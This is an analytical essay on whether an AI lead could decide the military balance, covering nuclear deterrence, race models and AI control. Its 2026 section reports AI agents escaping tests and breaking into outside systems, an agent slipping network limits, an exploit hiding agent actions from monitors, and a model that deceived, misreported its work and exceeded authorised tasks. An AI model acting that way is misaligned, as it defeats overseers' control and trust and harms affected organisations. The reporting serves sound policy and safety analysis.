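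Armed forces have particular trouble adopting AI. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examined how AI might affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyberattack and cyberdefence. They suggested that the US military use AI to strengthen mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. American forces might have to change important parts of how they operate to do this, and a lead over China in AI models doesn't make those changes happen.

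Lindsay (2025) went much further in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He argued that machines can observe and act but can't supply the judgement about goals, values and what a situation means that connects the two, so automated warfare makes armies depend more on people. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at close to zero. His point about judgement explains why a general can't hand over a war to a machine that has no stake in it. It is a weaker reason to expect limits on what AI can do in engineering, because designing a better torpedo doesn't require judgement about the purpose of the war.

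Ding's history may also be a poor guide if AI can do much of the work of adopting new technology. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and retrain workers, and much of that work is cognitive. But AI can't remove the time it takes to pour concrete, launch satellites, and test a weapon under realistic conditions. So the argument from diffusion makes a sudden military transformation unlikely, but it doesn't show that one over five or ten years is unlikely. A coalition's lead of a few months, or even two years, would decide the military balance only if the transformation were sudden.

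### The cyber evidence of 2026

Hacking could avoid most of these delays. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". According to The Washington Times (2025), his example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network give some idea of how near this is. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. However, the network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

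To disable a military, an attacker would have to break into many networks at about the same time. If it has a 30 per cent chance against each of ten networks and the attempts are independent, its chance of breaking into all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. At 95 per cent each, the chance is about 60 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a flaw in shared software could open several networks, and an alarm in one could lead defenders to close the rest. The calculation still shows why a model can be very dangerous to companies long before it can reliably disarm a state, and how quickly that could change as models improve.

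Nuclear command networks are harder to hack than companies' networks. The American system for detecting attacks and sending orders to nuclear forces has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and command posts. Nuclear states use several separate channels with different software, and some equipment isn't digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the networks for a long time, risking discovery. It also couldn't rehearse on the real networks, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a nuclear war, so it would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. Winter-Levy still considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, perhaps by delaying a response while other weapons struck.

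### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as it has this capability, even far richer and better-armed enemies will not dare to threaten its survival. To remove it, an attacker must destroy nearly all the weapons, stop the orders to fire them, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Strategists call an attack that succeeds completely a "splendid first strike".

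Submarines are the biggest difficulty for an attacker. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But the attacker would need to locate every submarine at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or jam the sensors.

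China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, but in the same interview Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed cheap countermeasures such as nets over roads, moving under cloud, and decoys, which a defender can build without equally good AI.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better accuracy and sensing had made nuclear forces increasingly vulnerable. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, aiming two at each of 200 silos would leave about 166 silos standing at 1985 accuracy and two at 2017 accuracy. Even at 2017 accuracy,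 the chance of destroying all 200 is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and the defender may launch its missiles before the warheads land.

Lieber and Press expected the strongest countries to be able to keep their nuclear forces safe and weaker ones to struggle, a narrower conclusion than the end of deterrence they are sometimes read as forecasting. A coalition with an AI lead might therefore threaten North Korea's arsenal well before Russia's. China is becoming a harder target. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) reported that it was on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and that the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 35 warheads out of 700, or 75 out of 1,500.

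In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) made a more careful case for Aschenbrenner's view. He argued that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive to attempt, and that AI could change the costs by the mid-2030s. Large groups of radar satellites might spot submarine wakes and track missile trucks, underwater drones might follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit might catch the missiles that survived. More accurate warheads could be smaller, so the attack might kill tens of thousands of people where an older plan would have killed millions. Leaders might then be less reluctant to order it.

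His argument depends on how much each side must pay to counter the other's next weapon. Missile defence is uneconomic if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but becomes economic if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Decoys would then shift the advantage back to the side with the missiles.

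Even the tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale supported it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and overheads, mostly office work, make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to drop by two-thirds or more. Pimpale thought many components could become much cheaper, since some cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His forecast is therefore possible, but it depends on changes in manufacturing as well as in office work.

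Whether a lead in AI would decide the military balance also depends on how long rivals have to respond. Missile defences take years to build, and everyone can see satellites. Winter-Levy said that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. During those years, rivals would build more missiles, put them on higher alert or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Pimpale accepted that these responses would work until the leader could build faster and more cheaply than its rivals.

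Some countermeasures to an AI lead need almost no technology. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggested that a frightened government might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if its leaders die. The Soviet Union built a similar system, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. A weaker state could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and wreck the climate, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib stressed that such measures would make an accidental nuclear war much more likely. An AI lead could therefore put everyone in greater danger without producing dominance.

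The attacker's own uncertainty may be the most durable protection. A president whose AI claimed to have located every Chinese weapon could not test the claim without starting a war. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute NIDS, reports that optimists about deterrence think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. But a government that had learned to trust its AI on thousands of lesser questions might trust it on this one too. Lalwani also allowed that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation, because many of the defender's options depend on having time to respond. Nobody can rule out a method of finding submarines that humans haven't thought of, but it would have to work the first time, against Russia as well as China, while both were trying to defeat it.

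A large lead would still be useful if deterrence holds. Goldstein and Salib expected the leader to win conventional and proxy wars in places its rival would not risk nuclear war over. If China led, the United States might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory. A coalition of democracies would face the same limit. It might protect Taiwan more easily or isolate China economically. Aschenbrenner's bargain goes further, since it would require China to give up its superintelligence project and accept inspections. A government that thought its survival depended on refusing could threaten nuclear war.

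### What the American monopoly achieved

As a precedent for such a bargain, Aschenbrenner cited the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he credited to American leadership. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the obvious test of whether a lead in a unique weapon can produce such a regime.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later, and it objected to losing its veto. The negotiators never reached agreement, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

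The United States gained little elsewhere from its nuclear monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, although he knew that only the United States had the bomb. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until May 1949, while an airlift supplied the city with food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the airlift or going further in Europe, but it did not make him give up what he already held.

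Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

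Moral reluctance was only one reason the American nuclear monopoly didn't force the Soviet Union to make concessions. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, too few to be sure of defeating a country that large, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The monopoly was therefore never decisive by Aschenbrenner's standard. Its failure doesn't prove that superintelligence would also fail, but he can't cite it as a success either. The episode also suggests that the holder of a unique weapon may overestimate what others will concede.

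The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US officials expected. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Three weeks later, before analysts had confirmed the test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

### The treaty that came afterwards

The nonproliferation regime developed under very different conditions. President Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, after the Soviet Union had already tested a hydrogen device. The speech led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Sharing peaceful technology had risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

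By 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The Americans and Soviets had submitted identical drafts of the treaty the year before. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a 2026 working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, describes how American thinking had changed. The threat of all-out nuclear war wasn't credible because such a war risked destroying everyone, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Washington increasingly sought agreements with Moscow to limit weapons and tests.

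The two superpowers cooperated because both feared a world with many nuclear states, and neither could disarm the other. That is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's sequence, but he was right that American power helped sustain the rules. West Germany and Japan could do without the bomb partly because the United States promised to defend them, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

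### The years after 1991

The closest precedent for the outcome Amodei wanted began when the Soviet Union collapsed. American leaders had already concluded from the Gulf War that they could shape what followed. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) quoted President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft on their plan to involve other countries while keeping "the strings of control" in American hands.

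The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the unipolar order after the Cold War would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that no country, or likely combination of countries, would find it worth trying to match it, and that this removed the contest for the top position that usually causes the largest wars. His prediction was right in one respect, since the great powers did not fight each other. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

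Nuno Monteiro replied to Wohlforth in *Unrest Assured* (2011), arguing that an order with one superpower prevents wars between great powers but causes other wars. A small state at odds with the superpower has no rival power to protect it, so it may resist, arm itself or seek nuclear weapons, and the superpower may attack it. Monteiro counted 13 years of American war in the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He calculated that the first two decades of American dominance made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. In the same period, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006.

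Wohlforth and Monteiro were partly measuring different things, and both can be right. A coalition with a commanding lead in AI might well avoid a war with China while fighting more often against weaker countries that refused its terms. Even in the 1990s, at the height of its advantage, the United States did not have the dominance Aschenbrenner described. Russia was poor and disorganised, but it kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and no American president tried to take them away.

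## Can a coalition in a race keep control of its own systems?

The third premise is that the coalition keeps control of its AI systems. Its lead is no use if those systems don't do what it intends. In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei, Tegmark rejected the entente strategy because he thought the coalition would lose control.

### The suicide race

Tegmark distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thought the race to AGI was a suicide race because if a country built AGI before anyone knew how to control it, the machines would displace that country's government as well as its rival's.

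He also expected the entente to make the danger worse. If the West scaled up its AI quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would then cut corners on safety. (*The Manhattan Trap*, a later paper, combines this argument with the danger of war.)

Tegmark's alternative was to go "full steam ahead" with what he called tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thought such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would, for its own benefit, set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show quantitatively that they could control it. He compared this to jet engines, which he said regulators require to have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour. For AI that might be uncontrollable, the standards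 would cover development as well as sale. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they would have a reason to press other countries to adopt them.

Tegmark defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so under this proposal a regulator would still have the hard task of determining which systems qualify. A very capable tool could also help someone build an AI that people can't control. And China would ban uncontrollable AGI out of national self-interest only if its leaders agreed that they couldn't control it.

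### Which comes first, capability or control?

Tegmark said that the date of AGI was irrelevant to his argument, which required that AGI arrive before a method of controlling it.

He gave several reasons to expect that order. Building a thinking machine has turned out to be easier than understanding a brain, just as people built flying machines long before they could build a mechanical bird. AI companies spent far less on control than on capability, and members of their safety teams had resigned in protest. Most alignment work trained models not to say bad things, which might still leave them with bad goals. The first AGI would probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

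Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that a company with a secret plan would want its competitors to have it too, because it would be better off losing the race to a controlled AGI than to an uncontrolled one. But a company might keep its plan secret because the plan would also show competitors how to build better AI. Or it might have a research programme that it expects to work but can't yet prove will work.

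Aschenbrenner had published a plan of roughly that sort four months earlier in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on the problem at OpenAI, and he agreed with Tegmark that it was unsolved. Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers, then training it to give more of the answers they liked. He expected this to fail once the raters could no longer judge the answers. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a language it has invented, no rater can tell whether the code has a back door.

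Aschenbrenner's answer was to "muddle through" in two stages. Researchers would first align systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. This is easier because people can often check work they couldn't have done, and AI assistants can point out suspicious lines. A model trained to be honest on questions people can check may also be honest on questions they can't. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI had tested a version of this idea by having a small model supervise a larger one. The larger model performed better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have. Researchers might also be able to read a model's written reasoning, or find patterns inside it that reveal lying. Once they trusted these systems, they would use millions of copies to align the next, much smarter ones.

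Tegmark wanted the control problem solved before AGI, while Aschenbrenner thought it could be solved between AGI and superintelligence, with AGI doing most of the research. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that his plan is circular, since the people in charge would rely on AI systems to tell them whether AI systems could be trusted. But if AGI can do this research reliably, the race isn't necessarily suicidal, and Tegmark's evidence that nobody had solved the problem by 2024 doesn't show that AGI can't.

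### When the danger is a matter of degree

Tegmark's conclusion is easiest to defend if the winner of the race is nearly certain to lose control of its AI systems. If that is less likely, racing is a gamble, and its appeal to each side depends on how much that side fears losing the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes this gamble with a model of two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Holding back gives a safety level of 1, and racing lowers it to 0.85. If that means a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0, a country sure to win by racing can expect 0.85. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. When W is less than 0.3, each does better if both hold back than if it races and is sure to win. When W is 0.5, holding back together is worth only 0.75 to each,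 so a sure winner would prefer it only if the chance of disaster from racing were above 25 per cent.

People who want to race usually think W is large. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence might let authoritarian governments rule for billions of years, and he doubted that misaligned AI was the biggest danger. But a dictatorship would need to control its superintelligence too. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that whoever builds superintelligence will control it, the chance of a permanent dictatorship run with superintelligence can't be more than 40 per cent, however likely China is to win. Both fears can be reasonable, but a higher chance of losing control makes an AI-powered dictatorship less likely.

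### A model of cutting corners

The standard mathematical account of such a race is older than the current rivalry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. It can be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team chooses it.
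- Enmity, e, is how much the team would hate to see another team succeed. At 0 it doesn't mind, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

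Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the stronger is ahead by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its reckless victory would then be worth about s − Δ. If it lets the stronger team win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

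The stronger team therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the weaker one to overtake it. Its safety is its lead, Δ, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the enmity is 0.8 and the stronger team's capability is 0.9. If the weaker team's capability is 0.7, the lead is 0.2. The stronger team then sets its safety at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the weaker team's capability is 0.3, the lead is 0.6, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. The table adds two cases with the same lead of 0.2 but less enmity.

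| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 59 per cent with two teams and 79 per cent with five, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when there are five.

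### What the model implies about a healthy lead

These results support much of what Aschenbrenner said. A team well ahead of its rivals takes more precautions out of self-interest alone. Merging teams generally makes the race safer, which supports his plan to combine the American laboratories.

But in the model, enmity matters as much as the lead, so halving the enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as doubling the lead. The calculation uses the weaker team's enmity, because the stronger team is guarding against a desperate attempt to overtake it. An American project would therefore be safer if Beijing had less to fear from an American victory. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference might help if Beijing believed it, but he proposed making it after the race was decided, too late to affect how either side ran it. Amodei's 2024 plan to have adversaries "give up competing with democracies"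 could increase the enmity.

The favourable result for a large lead also depends on Armstrong and colleagues' strong assumption that a team taking every precaution runs no risk. Tegmark denies that total safety is attainable. If even full precautions worked only 60 per cent of the time, the team with the large lead would succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and have a 55 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Even if its lead were large enough to let it take every precaution, it would still have a 40 per cent chance of causing one.

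In the model, the teams also agree about the danger. If the weaker team instead thinks the risk is imaginary and takes no precautions, the stronger team has to keep its safety below Δ to win. In the example, the stronger team's chance of causing a disaster then rises to 80 per cent with the small lead and 40 per cent with the large one.

Finally, each team starts with a fixed capability, whereas a real coalition would have to race to obtain its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. Some of that research has to be done on the systems that exist at the time, and a race replaces them sooner. If racing brings superintelligence forward by three years and adds one year to the coalition's lead, safety researchers have two fewer years. Aschenbrenner could reply that a month of work by millions of automated researchers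 is worth more than a year of work by today's few researchers. That may be true, but it again depends on whether the coalition can trust the automated researchers.

### Why only a clear leader can stop

Aschenbrenner replied to people who feared losing control that only a lead would give a coalition time to be cautious. He didn't expect anyone to prevent the race, arguing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a government that took the dangers seriously would also see how much it could lose by falling behind. The remaining option was a healthy lead, part of which the coalition could use for a pause.

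He wanted the option of stopping in the middle of the intelligence explosion because the methods of control would begin to fail then. In less than a year, AI might go from roughly human level, where existing methods mostly work, to far beyond it. Mistakes would become much more serious over the same months. The systems might also stop reasoning in readable English, and people would then lose one of their best ways of noticing deception. He wanted extremely high confidence in the methods before each tenfold increase in scale.

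The pause would also give engineers time to build other defences in case alignment failed. Aschenbrenner suggested cutting the data centre off from outside networks and spending as much computing power on monitoring the AI systems as on running them. He also suggested leaving biology and chemistry out of their training where possible. He didn't think these measures would reliably contain a true superintelligence, but they would leave more room for error.

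The length of pause needed depends on how far the leader has gone ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), with two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the AI that caused it still exists.

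Suppose safety research moves half as fast as AI development at full speed, and the leader is six months of full-speed work above the threshold. Safety research then needs 12 months to catch up, so a six-month pause would close only half the gap. A two-year lead would cover the 12 months, but most estimates from 2026 put the United States only four to eight months ahead.

### Would the leader stop?

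A leader that is far enough ahead to pause won't necessarily do so. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh found, the leader behaves much as Aschenbrenner hoped. It races to a certain distance above the threshold, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time. If the two firms draw level, they hold back only if they aren't too far above the threshold.

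The firms race if the danger is low, but racing stops being an equilibrium if the danger is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, and a firm may race just because it expects the other to. For example, suppose two equally advanced firms can each increase profits by 20 per cent a year if both race, safety research moves at half speed, and the danger is constant above the threshold. Holding back together is then more profitable than racing forever if the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent a year. That is a high risk for firms to accept, and the model includes only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government would weigh its security as well as money.

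The two models seem to give conflicting results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 0.8, this ignorance reduces the average chance of disaster from 59 to 38 per cent. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety only once, so information can only help them judge how reckless to be, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and change speed. Two governments competing over several years are more like those firms, so a coalition hoping to pause would want to know how advanced China's unreleased models are.

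Uncertainty about the danger could also prevent a pause. Aschenbrenner imagined leaders who catch a system misbehaving in a test, adjust its training, and then see measurements that look fine but that nobody fully understands. If they paused and found nothing, they would appear to have wasted part of their lead.

Economists normally expect investors to wait when a mistake could be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that in the usual theory investors can lose only the money they invest, and that the prospect of coming second makes waiting less attractive. A rival's AI can still ruin a country that waits, so waiting protects the country from only part of the danger.

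In June 2024 Aschenbrenner himself wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and two years later several had to decide whether to make them.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning and shows the difficulty with it, because when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead and the rule doesn't require any of them to stop.

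Some companies paused work anyway after their own models broke into other organisations' systems. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses came within six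 months of Anthropic dropping the pledge.

OpenAI had to pause work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after what The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training* called an "11-day pause".

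OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It said the agents hadn't found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own assurance that it was safe to resume training.

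In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. This was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within its users' limits. OpenAI had trained it to give up less easily, and it is hard to train a system to keep going when it meets obstacles without also making it more likely to push past restrictions.

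This and a British government test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra are some evidence for Tegmark's claim that control lags behind capability. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Two comparisons between models are too few to establish a general rule, and neither model was a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could also point out that testers noticed the problems and OpenAI held one of the models back, as he would expect from muddling through.

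The companies did more than he had given them credit for in 2024. They stopped valuable work while competitors were close behind, and OpenAI kept a stronger model off the market. But OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, compared with the six months he had in mind. The September pause used about a twentieth of a seven-month lead. The pauses also followed embarrassing failures whose causes engineers could find and fix. No company has yet stopped for months because its measurements looked ambiguous. Withholding a release is a smaller step than pausing training, since OpenAI kept refining the underlying model. During an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous system might be one that a company never releases.

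### From companies to states

A company that pauses for 11 days risks losing customers, but a government that pauses in a military race might think it was risking its independence. *Racing to the Precipice* would call this higher enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

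The companies were also acting in public. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it faces scrutiny from customers and outside evaluators. A secret government project would have fewer outside observers, and its leaders could classify its failures. It might therefore lack much of the pressure that helped produce the pauses of 2026.

A government is in one respect better placed than a company to stop, because it can order every laboratory in the country to pause at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner gave this as a reason for government involvement. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the industry to slow down, which suggests they also saw a limit to what one company could do alone.

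No government has yet had to choose between keeping its lead in AI and pausing for a long time, and the conduct of companies can't show how one would choose. The Trump administration has already cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. That is weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency, but any official who wanted to keep a training run going could make the same argument.

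## Why might rivals attack before the lead becomes decisive?

A country that is losing the race to superintelligence can try to catch up, wait for the winner's terms, or attack the leader's project while it still can. The coalition's plan works only if no rival successfully attacks. An attack could begin with a hacker or a bribed employee quietly spoiling months of work, rather than with missiles, and the government responsible might never admit it.

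### Why a weakening country might fight

A country makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. (In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes its enemy is about to strike.) In 1914 leading German generals wanted war sooner rather than later, because they expected Russia's rearmament to make its army too strong for them by about 1917.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why negotiation often can't remove this motive. War is wasteful, so there should normally be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two evenly matched countries are quarrelling over something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 30 is better for both.

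Countries can fail to reach a deal that would avoid war because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. They can also face a commitment problem, since no court can hold a country to generous terms once it has become stronger. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while the odds are still even.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose a coalition and its rival will share influence worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would settle their shares for the remaining years. They are equally strong now, so by fighting immediately the rival can expect 0.5 a year, or 5 in total, minus its losses from the war.

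If the rival is declining slowly, a war next year might win it 0.46 a year for nine years, or 4.14 in total. That is 0.86 less than it could expect from fighting now, and the coalition can make up the difference because it has influence worth up to 1 to give away this year. If the rival's strength is about to collapse, a war next year might win it only 0.1 a year, or 0.9 in total, which is 4.1 less than it could expect from fighting now. Even if the coalition gave it all of this year's influence, the rival would still be 3.1 worse off than if it had fought. The coalition could promise larger shares in later years, but by then it would have little reason to keep the promise.

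A rapid intelligence explosion would resemble the collapse, while the gradual spread of AI through factories and armies would resemble the slow decline. The conditions that would make a short lead decisive would therefore also give rivals the most reason to attack.

### A rival's calculation

Suppose a rival expects a 0.1 share of world influence if the coalition wins, and 0.5 if it successfully sabotages the coalition's project. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds and c its cost to the rival, including any retaliation. If failed sabotage leaves the rival with 0.1, it does better to attack when

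q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.1 − c > 0.1, which simplifies to q × 0.4 > c.

If sabotage has a 50% chance of success, the rival attacks when the cost is below 0.2. If the coalition promises the rival 0.4 even after defeat, and the rival believes it, success is worth only 0.1 more to the rival than defeat. The rival then attacks only if the cost is below 0.05.

How much a rival would lose by attacking depends heavily on the method. It might lose 0.02 from a cyberattack that nobody can trace, 0.15 from a limited strike, and more from a nuclear war than any share of influence could be worth. In this example, a rival that believed the offer would give up the strike but not the cyberattack.

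### Success and failure both threaten rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that rivals would act on this kind of reasoning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Schmidt had spent years urging the United States to stay ahead of China, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied training data to AI laboratories.

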